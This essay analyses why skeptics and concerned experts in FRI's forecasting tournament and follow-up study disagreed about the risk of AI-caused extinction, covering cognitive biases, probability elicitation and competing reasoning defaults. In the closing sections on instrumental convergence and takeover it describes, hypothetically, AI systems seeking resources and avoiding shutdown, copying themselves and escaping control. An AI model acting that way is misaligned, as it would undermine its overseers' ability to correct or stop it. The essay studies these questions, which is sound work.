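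Detail can mislead in a similar way. A story can never be more probable than any one of its parts. If AI has a 10% chance of escaping human control, and a 20% chance of killing everyone once it has escaped, the chance of both is 2%. But a detailed story is often easier to believe than a bare statement. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways a break could happen. An account in which an AI copies itself, earns money online and orders the ingredients for a disease could also become more convincing with each step, even though each step makes it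 less probable.

The usual remedy is to break the story into steps, but this can make the estimate too low. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that people may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise pulls the result down. If five premises each warrant 95%, their product is 77%, but a cautious person who gives each 80% gets 33%. Using only one or two premises, however, risks hiding how many things must happen together. Carlsmith also felt that his own argument described "a very specific way things could go", yet his estimate of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 rose to more than 10%. Scenario bias could thus make an estimate too high or too low, depending on whether a person judges the story whole or in pieces.

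People can also turn a possibility into a probability when they lack information. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces seen. One has a star and two are blank. At least one face has a star, so you can be 1/6 confident of rolling a star. Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might go by the faces you have seen and answer 1/3.

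Lohn divides an expert's view of AI into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 100%. The probability the expert states is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the sum of the two certainties. An expert with 25% certainty of catastrophe, 75% certainty of safety and no ignorance would say 25%. So would an expert with 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance. The second expert has hardly any evidence for a catastrophe but can't rule one out. If many of the concerned group's estimates were like the second expert's, Blake's complaint would be largely right.

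Lohn calculates that the skeptics and the concerned could have given probabilities 250 times apart even if both groups had equally little evidence for catastrophe (0.05%), as long as the skeptics were far more certain that it would not happen. But Lohn thinks the groups' arguments suggest that they also disagreed about how strong the case for catastrophe was. Asking each expert separately how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is would show whether they did.

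### Trouble with very small numbers

The tournament team's survey of the public suggests a simpler explanation, that people give high estimates because they do not know how to express a very small chance. When respondents saw the odds of other unlikely events, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell about 600,000-fold. Their median for extinction from any cause fell by a similar factor, to 1 in 15 million. The respondents were, according to Williams, college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, so a lack of schooling does not explain the high estimates.

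The researchers' second version changed two things at once, asking for odds instead of percentages and listing examples. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One argued that people usually see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and long odds in lotteries, so 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are the same. Another suspected that the examples mattered, offered a small bet on it, and proposed an experiment that would pair percentages with examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and odds with examples of ordinary ones, such as a coin toss.

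Other research supports the first reader on the direction of the effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present risks, reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20". Someone expressing a given amount of worry will therefore choose a larger number when answering in percentages. But this is unlikely to account for a several-hundred-thousand-fold drop, so the examples probably caused much of it.

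If examples affect estimates that much, they could have influenced the experts too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' first median for extinction was 6%. However, the superforecasters had the same material and began at 0.5%, so the list could explain the gap only if the experts relied on it more. The list may also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought that many others had treated Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the most pessimistic views available, and had not wanted to go higher.

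The experts' other answers suggest that they don't have a general problem with small numbers. They gave 0.02% for AI extinction by 2030 and 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, so they could use figures far below 1% when they thought the risk was that small. It would be strange for the question format to raise only their later AI estimates. Still, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, FRI listed finding better methods as an aim for future tournaments.

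Some distrust of tiny probabilities is also justified. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps to extinction and gets one in a million, the lowest final forecast among the skeptics. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, that possibility alone adds 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated figure. An expert who refuses to go as low as one in a million may therefore be reasoning well. But this argument does not raise an estimate to 20%, the concerned group's final median, unless the expert already thinks extinction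 is fairly likely if the reasoning is flawed.

### Alarm about other dangers

We would expect people who habitually picture the worst to worry about more than AI. The tournament provides some evidence that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The most extreme estimates came from people who misjudged what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of each group that predicted others' answers least accurately with the fifth that did so most accurately. Among experts, the least accurate fifth put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 32%, and the most accurate fifth put it at 1.1%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 7% and 0.4%.

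The commenter who proposed personality tests for the participants expected to find more neuroticism among those worried about AI, since anxious people may start with a strong sense that the world is dangerous. The commenter thought this might explain why people who disagreed about extinction from AI largely agreed about the near future. An anxious temperament could also raise a person's estimates of other dangers. Karger suggested another cause for the correlation, a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. A person could have good reasons to believe the world is fragile, and that belief would raise all of their estimates just as anxiety would.

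The two groups' agreement about natural disasters is harder to reconcile with the worst-case explanation, because few catastrophes are easier to picture than an asteroid strike, a favourite subject of films. Vividness evidently does not raise an estimate much when there are records to check it against. Nor did the concerned group in the follow-up study expect more of every bad outcome. They gave a 2% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, while the skeptics gave 4%. (The survey's outcomes excluded one another, so the weight that the concerned put on extinction left less for everything else.)

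### Precaution and the closing survey

The decision sense of possibilism has defenders in the debate about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on public risk assessment, argues that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before people should take a warning seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The article considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. It replies that in practice we must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. The principle therefore still requires someone to judge whether the danger is credible.

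If worst-case reasoning were the concerned group's main reason for worry, they should have named it in the closing survey, which asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics named caution about unlikely but extreme outcomes as one of the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned group did. One skeptic, Claire, wrote that nobody knows what advanced AI will make possible, so "we should prepare/scenario plan for the absolute worst". Another, Eve, thought the speed of progress justified a precautionary approach.

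The concerned argued that extinction was likely. One of them, Yael, wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Another, Teshi, whose estimate was around 60%, thought people should expect to lose control to any AI much more capable than humans, and that the AI's aims would then shape the planet. Teshi added that this was not "a strong claim about a specific causal pathway".

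These answers are good evidence against the decision sense of worst-case reasoning. People who mainly thought that a small chance of extinction justified drastic action would have had good reason to say so, and that argument would have been easier to defend than a forecast of 20%. The skeptics seem to have found the argument persuasive themselves and attributed it to their opponents.

The answers also cast some doubt on the idea that detailed stories misled the concerned group, because they show that the group was at least aware of the error Blake attributed to it. Teshi disclaimed any particular story, and Yael listed the lack of a "very concrete story for everybody dying" among the skeptics' best points. Pascal acknowledged the skeptics' objection that showing how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a forecast.

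But being aware of a bias does not protect people from it, and a survey of arguments is a poor way to detect one. Someone whose estimate has risen because they spent years picturing disaster will sincerely report that disaster is likely, and give arguments that may or may not be sound. Loss of control may look like the default outcome to the concerned partly because the idea is so familiar to them. Everything they wrote is therefore compatible with worst-case reasoning in the belief sense.

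Their behaviour as forecasters gives slightly better evidence. Several members of the group had strong public records on short-range questions, which would be surprising if they regularly mistook what they could picture for what was likely. But such questions rarely concern unprecedented disasters, so the records may not show whether they make that mistake about those disasters. One concerned participant also lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% during the study, partly because the public and leading figures had begun to take the danger seriously. That change is not what one would expect from Furedi's account of people who fear the unknown.

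Researchers could test Blake's explanation more directly by asking half of a group of worried experts to write out several benign futures in detail before forecasting, and the other half to forecast straight away. If disaster seems likely to these experts mainly because it is easier to picture, the first half should give clearly lower estimates.

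## The case that superforecasters lacked information, and the study that tested it

When FRI published the tournament results in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a reason why so few people had changed their minds. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he wrote that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before they signed up. He thought this might be true even of some of the AI experts, if they worked on things like robot arms. In his view, a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

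Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, wrote about it in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated AI risk. McCluskey admitted to having spent so much time on the forum as to forget that some smart people thought recent advances in AI were mostly hype. McCluskey disagreed with them but was "unprepared to explain why". McCluskey also hadn't noticed anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though FRI's expert sample did include well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Another participant, Damien Laird, had complained in March 2023 that team members wrote fewer comments and messages as the months went by.

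If these accounts are right, the people who knew the arguments explained them badly to listeners who were busy with other things. Explaining the arguments better should then raise the superforecasters' estimates.

The superforecasters could have lacked arguments about AI risk or facts about how fast AI was progressing. One such argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. A forecaster could know this argument and still misjudge the pace of progress, or follow every new model without having considered the argument. Discussion in 2023 could supply missing arguments but not facts about AI progress in 2025, so FRI's follow-up study mainly tested whether the superforecasters lacked arguments.

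### How the study worked

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with neutral moderators. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and the researchers or other participants had noticed their careful explanations and cooperative manner. For the concerned group, FRI looked for 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Three of the 11 nevertheless began at 10% or lower,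 one of them at 4%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted a million years, with world population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.

The work ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that advanced AI could make this century decisive for humanity's long-term future. They also received other readings on AI risk recommended by the foundation's staff. Most attended three hour-long sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

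Most of the discussion took place on an online forum that FRI built for the project. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, steering the conversation and asking follow-up questions. They also intervened a few times on the forum when exchanges became combative.

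FRI asked for three to ten hours a week and paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants spent part of that time forecasting possible cruxes, which would have taken only about ten hours at the pace FRI recommended. The typical skeptic spent more time on AI alone than the 40 to 50 hours the tournament required for all its subjects together. That answers much of Alexander's complaint, although it came after the participants had finished and before FRI had published anything about them.

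### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, of which the skeptics accounted for only 0.02. If they had been missing important arguments, they should have accounted for most of the change.

Percentage points exaggerate the contrast between the two groups' changes, because anyone who starts at 0.1% can double their forecast and hardly change the gap. In proportion, each group's median moved by a fifth, toward the other's. These shifts were still very small compared with the gap. The higher median was 250 times the lower one at the start and about 167 times at the end. Although the skeptics' median rose, their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% because the two most worried skeptics lowered their forecasts.

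In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts, five kept them and nobody raised them. These are the six changes:

| Start | End | Reason the participant gave |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that does not cause extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing awareness of the danger in recent months |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
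| 22.9% | 17.5% | Evidence that *Homo sapiens* did less than expected to wipe out other human species |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation, which the participant had previously left out |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six cited the way governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, regulators were beginning to react, and by the end of May many leading figures in the field had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. The six lowered their forecasts by a total of 55 percentage points, and the three who cited these reactions accounted for 38 of those points. If those three had kept their original forecasts and the other three had still changed theirs, the group's median would have stayed at 25% instead of falling.

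Only the participant who began at 65% clearly credited the project's discussions. The discussions had made this person think harder about futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, perhaps because the AI needs time to use up the Earth's resources or keeps some people alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant now gave such outcomes a 10% chance, and their forecast had fallen by the same 10 percentage points. This person had therefore probably become less sure that a takeover would kill everyone, without thinking a takeover any less likely.

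### What changed the skeptics' forecasts

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error. A few had clearly encountered considerations new to them. The largest rise in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a participant who had begun to worry about a period in which AIs would gain more and more control over humans before they were clearly superior. The participant compared this to the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. Another skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly out of concern that people might depend on AI so heavily that they would use it even where it could do harm.

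A third skeptic raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence and learning that the other person in the discussion was more worried than expected. This fits Alexander's suggestion. But the skeptic later came to expect AI to stagnate, because they thought regulation would probably restrict the open-source work behind recent advances. They then lowered their estimate and ended at 2%, down from 3% at the start.

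Other changes had little to do with the case for AI risk. One skeptic doubled their forecast after seeing that most people's were higher, but still ended at 0.02%, down from 0.1% at the start. Another went from 0.05% to 0.07% after reflecting that 77 years is a very long time. A third went from 0.2% to 0.1% because working step by step through a series of questions from Carlsmith's report had given them an answer about a hundred times lower than their original forecast. This skeptic admitted to having aimed high out of uncertainty and a dislike of forecasting zero. Open Philanthropy separately paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on its questions.

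One participant raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2%, as they reread the definition of existential catastrophe. They raised it partly because they realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last humans died much later, and partly because people who had helped to develop AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, were concerned. They lowered it partly because they worked out that a world economy of under $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of the population.

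Another skeptic made a proportionally much larger change without needing a new argument about AI. They had started at one in 100 million. During a call, they guessed there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would lead them to change the forecast, and that if so, they would almost certainly raise it. The skeptic recalled, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low."

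This follows from the rules of probability. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For some event E that might happen in the meantime,

forecast now = P(E) × forecast if E happens + P(not E) × forecast if E does not happen

If the forecast has a 50% chance of rising tenfold and a 50% chance of staying the same, its average future value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the current figure, so the current figure is too low by that factor. People can expect to change their minds, but if they expect their forecast to move in a known direction on average, they have not yet taken account of something they already believe.

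The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, to one in a million, and admitted that this second increase had "very little in the way of logic" behind it. The group's median did not change, because the forecast was still far below it. Someone who can revise a forecast a hundredfold for such reasons did not have a precise belief to start with, so a test of whether arguments changed that belief can only be rough.

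### Whether the groups understood each other

The skeptics might have kept their views because they never absorbed what the other side told them. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues used the closing survey to compare how each group described its own case with how its opponents described it.

The skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples. The concerned group reported all three points in much the same terms. Stella, a concerned participant, explained that the arguments for AI risk use long lines of reasoning and vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong. The concerned group's list covered two other points less fully: the lack of evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and the view that 2100 is too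 soon for AI that dangerous.

The skeptics also described the concerned group's case well. Both groups mentioned the speed of recent progress, the weakness of base rates for unprecedented events, the pressure on companies to be less cautious, instrumental convergence, and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend). Blake, who thought the concerned group was biased towards catastrophe, could still state its complaint that the skeptics had offered "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern."

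In a comment on FRI's summary of the study, Alex Lawsen noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first point on the concerned group's own list. This was Yael's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because this argument reverses the skeptics' main one, that many things would have to go wrong.

However, the survey asked only for the three best arguments, so the skeptics may have left this one out because they found it weak. Blake, at least, had heard it from Wesley, a concerned participant, who said in one of their calls that there were many ways the future could go and that "very few of them leave humans alive".

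Gus gave clearer evidence that some skeptics already knew the arguments. Gus had followed the case for instrumental convergence, but had discussed enough similar thought experiments at college to think people should be very skeptical of them. Gus also doubted that the two sides would settle the matter. Explaining an argument further is unlikely to persuade someone who already knows it and gives that kind of argument little weight.

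Some skeptics said they lacked technical knowledge. When FRI asked about the future price of computing power, Blake warned the others, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Eve, another skeptic, said something similar about the same question. Neither needed to know the price of computer chips to follow the argument that a very capable AI would seek power. But a lack of technical knowledge could affect their judgment of how soon such an AI might exist, or whether engineers could control it.

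People can also repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper level of understanding may exist and might take longer to reach. The researchers judged the quality of the summaries themselves, and during the project they did not directly ask participants whether their opponents had understood them.

The researchers did ask participants what they thought of the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

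In a stricter test, each skeptic would write a long essay making the concerned case as persuasively as they could. The researchers could then mix these essays with ones written by concerned participants and ask concerned readers to tell them apart. If the readers could not, it would be hard to maintain that the skeptics had not understood the concerned case.

### Limits of the test

Each group had only 11 people, so the headline figure for each is the median person's forecast. FRI also had no control group of similar people who forecast twice, eight weeks apart, without debating in between. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news, which could have pushed people either way. Official attention to AI reassured some concerned participants, while GPT-4 and warnings from well-known researchers gave skeptics reasons to worry more.

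The test was also lopsided, because FRI gave the extra reading and the sessions with outside specialists to the skeptics, who spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group. This was a sensible way to find out whether the skeptics lacked arguments for concern, but it was a much weaker test of whether the concerned group lacked good objections, which is what readers who thought the experts talked mostly to one another had suspected. The concerned group's median did fall, but the reasons its members gave do not suggest that the skeptics' objections lowered it.

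Open Philanthropy paid for the study, recommended concerned participants and readings, and provided one of the sources of outside expertise. The foundation has long treated AI as a serious risk, so any bias from its involvement probably helped the concerned side present its case well. That makes the skeptics' failure to change their views harder to dismiss. But the people whom one foundation's staff know and recommend may share one version of the case for concern, and the skeptics might have found another version more persuasive.

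One such version puts less emphasis on extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He would also count a takeover in which the economy grew rapidly and many humans stayed alive, because people would have lost control of their future. Josh Rosenberg replied that FRI chose the definition after consulting worried experts, who thought it covered enough of what mattered. FRI had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The skeptics' figure was about eight times higher under this less demanding definition, but the gap between the groups was still very large. FRI had found loss of control hard to define, and Rosenberg welcomed better wording for future studies.

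It is also hard to say how much anyone should have expected the beliefs of FRI's participants to change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. These researchers rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Adversarial collaborators in science usually design studies together to test their competing predictions, while FRI's participants mostly exchanged arguments about events decades away. We would therefore expect small changes in a study like FRI's, even if some of the arguments were new to participants.

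The study's most contested limitation is that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the skeptics because they were skeptical. In the comments on FRI's announcement, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament argued that the result still counted against the concerned group. The superforecaster reasoned that supporters of a long, informal argument should trust it less if careful people with no particular reason to be biased spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced, but acknowledged that this would be less clear if the argument depended on technical knowledge the skeptics lacked. A participant in the study replied that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be very different evidence from failing to convince ones chosen because they already disagreed.

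One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group took a position between them. FRI had selected the skeptics for their low estimates, so they had to start low. But if deeper engagement had exposed holes in their early thinking, their estimates could have risen by a few percentage points, and they did not.

The superforecaster then pointed out that the tournament's superforecasters had not been picked for their views on AI and had not moved towards the experts either. This is a fair reply, but the tournament's discussions were patchy. The follow-up had better discussions with a narrower group. Nobody has yet given superforecasters with a normal spread of views 80 hours and well-prepared opponents. FRI's selection rule for the follow-up excluded those who started at 2% or 5%, who might have been the most willing to move.

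Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against a failure of engagement or understanding "moderate" in their summary and main discussion, but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because the result depends on 11 people whom FRI chose because of their doubts.

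## The case that the two groups start from different assumptions

If the skeptics understood the case for concern and still rejected it, the two groups may disagree about something broader than AI. This is Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth hypothesis. They noticed that arguments about AI kept turning into arguments about which kinds of evidence to trust and which past cases resemble an unprecedented event. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For skeptics, it was that AI would kill everyone when humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned group, it was that humans would go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

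A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann gives some reason to look for a difference in starting assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that if two perfectly rational people start from the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal. FRI's participants debated their forecasts for eight weeks and the group medians still ended more than a hundredfold apart, so at least one of the theorem's conditions failed. Different starting probabilities are an obvious candidate, but some participants may have reasoned badly or doubted that their opponents were reasoning well, and the theorem doesn't show which of these happened.

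Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the fourth hypothesis had "significant evidence" behind it. This evidence is mostly what participants wrote and said, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of their project. The hypothesis is appealing partly because other explanations did badly, which would make any untested explanation look better.

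### Default success and default failure

Teshi, one of the concerned participants, gave the clearest account of how the groups' reasoning differed. According to Teshi, skeptics tended to list the events that would have to happen for humans to go extinct, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning, because it treats survival as the outcome unless everything on the list happens. Teshi and many others in the concerned group used "default-failure" reasoning, in which they listed what would have to happen for humans to survive, multiplied those probabilities, and treated extinction as the outcome otherwise.

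Teshi used letters, but an example with numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose extinction needs six steps, including someone building an AI far more capable than people, the AI acquiring harmful aims, and nobody stopping it in time. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 53%.

Now suppose survival needs three things. For example, engineers must learn to control such an AI, every developer must use their method, and the method must keep working as AI improves. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves 27% for extinction. That is about 17 times the estimate of the person who gives even odds to every step towards disaster, even though being 90% confident in every safeguard sounds more optimistic.

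The chances of extinction and survival add up to 100%, so both methods must give the same answer when applied properly, and a forecaster can use one to check the other. Someone who puts extinction at 1.6% and accepts that survival needs those three things must be about 99.5% sure of each. If a forecaster instead puts extinction at 27% and accepts that it takes six steps, they must give each step about 80%. A forecaster who finds the converted figures absurd has made a mistake in one of the lists.

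Three skeptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group. The usual mistake with such chains is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose we think advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, each of the six steps has a 10% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 90% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, as before, but the chance of all six is now about 27% instead of 1.6%. Nearly all of that 27% comes from the hard case. If one step happens, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the other steps more likely.

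Assuming success by default can also leave out other routes to extinction. Ten independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance of causing extinction, would together give about a 15% chance.

Default failure has the opposite weakness, because people might survive even if something on the list goes wrong. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought humanity would probably be fine if researchers learned how to supervise AI on work too difficult for people to check and how to prevent AI from merely pretending to share its makers' aims. If researchers solved neither problem, Wesley still gave humanity about even odds, because "maybe we'll just get lucky". Allowing for that much luck would cut the 27% in the earlier example to about 14%.

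Dependence between the requirements matters less here, at least when each is likely to hold. The chance of extinction would be 10% if the three requirements always held or failed together, and 30% if no two ever failed together.

Carlsmith noted that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. This reluctance makes the estimated risk too low when they multiply the probabilities of steps leading to extinction, but too high when they multiply the probabilities of requirements for survival. For example, three survival requirements at 99% each imply about a 3% chance of extinction, compared with 27% if each is put at 90%.

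A sensible model would probably mix the two forms. Suppose that extinction requires very capable AI to arrive (90%), at least one of three safeguards to fail (27%), and the failure to kill everyone (50%). Multiplying these gives about a 12% chance of extinction. In this model several things must go wrong, as skeptics argue, but one of them can happen in several ways, as the concerned argue.

### Which past cases count

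The default people choose depends partly on the past cases they have in mind. Skeptics pointed to the slow spread of earlier technologies and to failed predictions of disaster. Blake listed the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet, the millennium bug and nuclear war, though Blake admitted that it was too early to judge the last. Blake thought such theories had sounded reasonable to many people at the time but had not accounted for how complicated the world is.

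Blake also thought it suspicious that the predicted disaster would fall within a single human lifetime. Wesley had compared humanity to the driver of a car with an increasingly powerful engine and no working brakes. Wesley couldn't say how the driver would die, but expected a crash unless someone fixed the engine. Blake replied that a crash would be no surprise, but the concerned group was predicting one "between mile marker 1 and 1.1".

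Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives an event that has not happened in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century, which is lower than the skeptics' median. But none of those centuries contained an AI more capable than people, so the estimate covers only older dangers.

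Failed predictions of doom offer much weaker support for a very low estimate. After thirty failures in a row, the next prediction would still have about a 3% chance of coming true, and it would take about a thousand failures to justify 0.1%. Nobody could also ever compile a list that included a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

The concerned group cited what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them, and Wesley pointed to the other human species that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* emerged. The comparison is obviously flawed because people will choose how to train AI, and mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. Many species have also survived the arrival of humans. Claire remarked that people mostly leave ants alone, and Blake asked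 who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach. Another skeptic, Ike, acknowledged that humans had caused many extinctions without intending to, so an AI might not need a motive for killing people.

The two sides could cite the same history to support opposite conclusions. Blake counted nuclear war among the predicted disasters that had not occurred. Riley, on the concerned side, cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that the world had come very close to nuclear war, and argued that governments had managed both nuclear weapons and climate change badly. Karger told Rodriguez that this kind of disagreement is about whether regulators are generally good or bad at their jobs. Someone who thinks regulators are generally good at their jobs has a reason to expect humanity to handle AI, whatever its capabilities.

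A debate about AI that improves AI raised the same difficulty. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that many technologies help to produce more of themselves. Books spread the knowledge needed to print books, and computer chips help engineers design better chips, but neither led to explosive growth. Whether a feedback loop does so depends on its strength. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total is only twice the first improvement (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), but if each leads to a larger one, the total grows without limit. Xander, from the concerned group, thought AI differed from books and chips because the supply of inventors had always limited growth, and AI could increase that supply. Both accepted that the loop existed but disagreed about which precedents to use in judging its strength.

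Wesley thought forecasters should rely less on past cases here than usual, and argued that nobody should begin with extreme confidence because different sets of cases suggest different starting points. This is a good argument against the lowest forecasts. Someone who gives the species comparison a 5% chance of being the right one, and thinks it implies a 20% chance of extinction, should already forecast a 1% chance. A skeptic could answer that people can always find another alarming comparison, and that each needs a reason before it deserves even 5%. One concerned participant did treat the species comparison as evidence that could change, and lowered their estimate during the study after better understanding how often other species had died out once humans arose. We would expect that from someone who starts from an unusual assumption, but not from someone fixated on a worst case.

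### Futures that nobody has described

Blake and Wesley came closest to the root of their disagreement when they discussed futures neither could describe. Blake thought AI could end humanity and doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time, yet gave extinction a very low probability. Wesley could not see how these views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for "a million things I haven't even thought of", and Blake said this might be fair.

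Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can predict the future, Wesley saw no reason to assume that people survive in 99% of the unpredicted outcomes. Random rearrangements of the atoms in the universe would almost never contain living humans.

Two people can agree about every scenario they can name and still give very different estimates of extinction risk. Suppose Anna and Ben both think the scenarios they can describe cover 20% of possible futures, and that 5% of those futures end in extinction. These scenarios contribute 1 percentage point to the risk. If Anna thinks extinction happens in 0.1% of the remaining futures, her total is about 1.1%. If Ben thinks it happens in 25% of them, his total is 21%. Discussing the named scenarios again would not narrow this gap.

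Neither default is fully convincing. The future will develop from a world with eight billion people who want to live, so we can't predict it well by imagining a random arrangement of atoms. But people survived past surprises without facing any competitor as capable as themselves. Wesley suspected that forecasting questions could not settle most of the disagreements in the call.

### Whether AI would develop dangerous goals

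The main theoretical argument in the debate was instrumental convergence. An AI could pursue almost any goal, from curing a disease to adding money to a bank account, more effectively with more resources, and it might fail completely if it were shut down. An AI that plans well would therefore try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. People also use resources and can switch an AI off, so unless the AI's goal gives some weight to human lives, its most efficient plan may harm people.

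Skeptics generally accepted that this could happen, but they objected in 2023 that nobody had demonstrated it in practice and that theory could show only that it was possible. Several also argued that AI could have a vast range of goals, and that killing everyone would help achieve few of them. Blake imagined an AI that wanted only "a quiet space alone with a few solar panels" where it could do mathematics forever.

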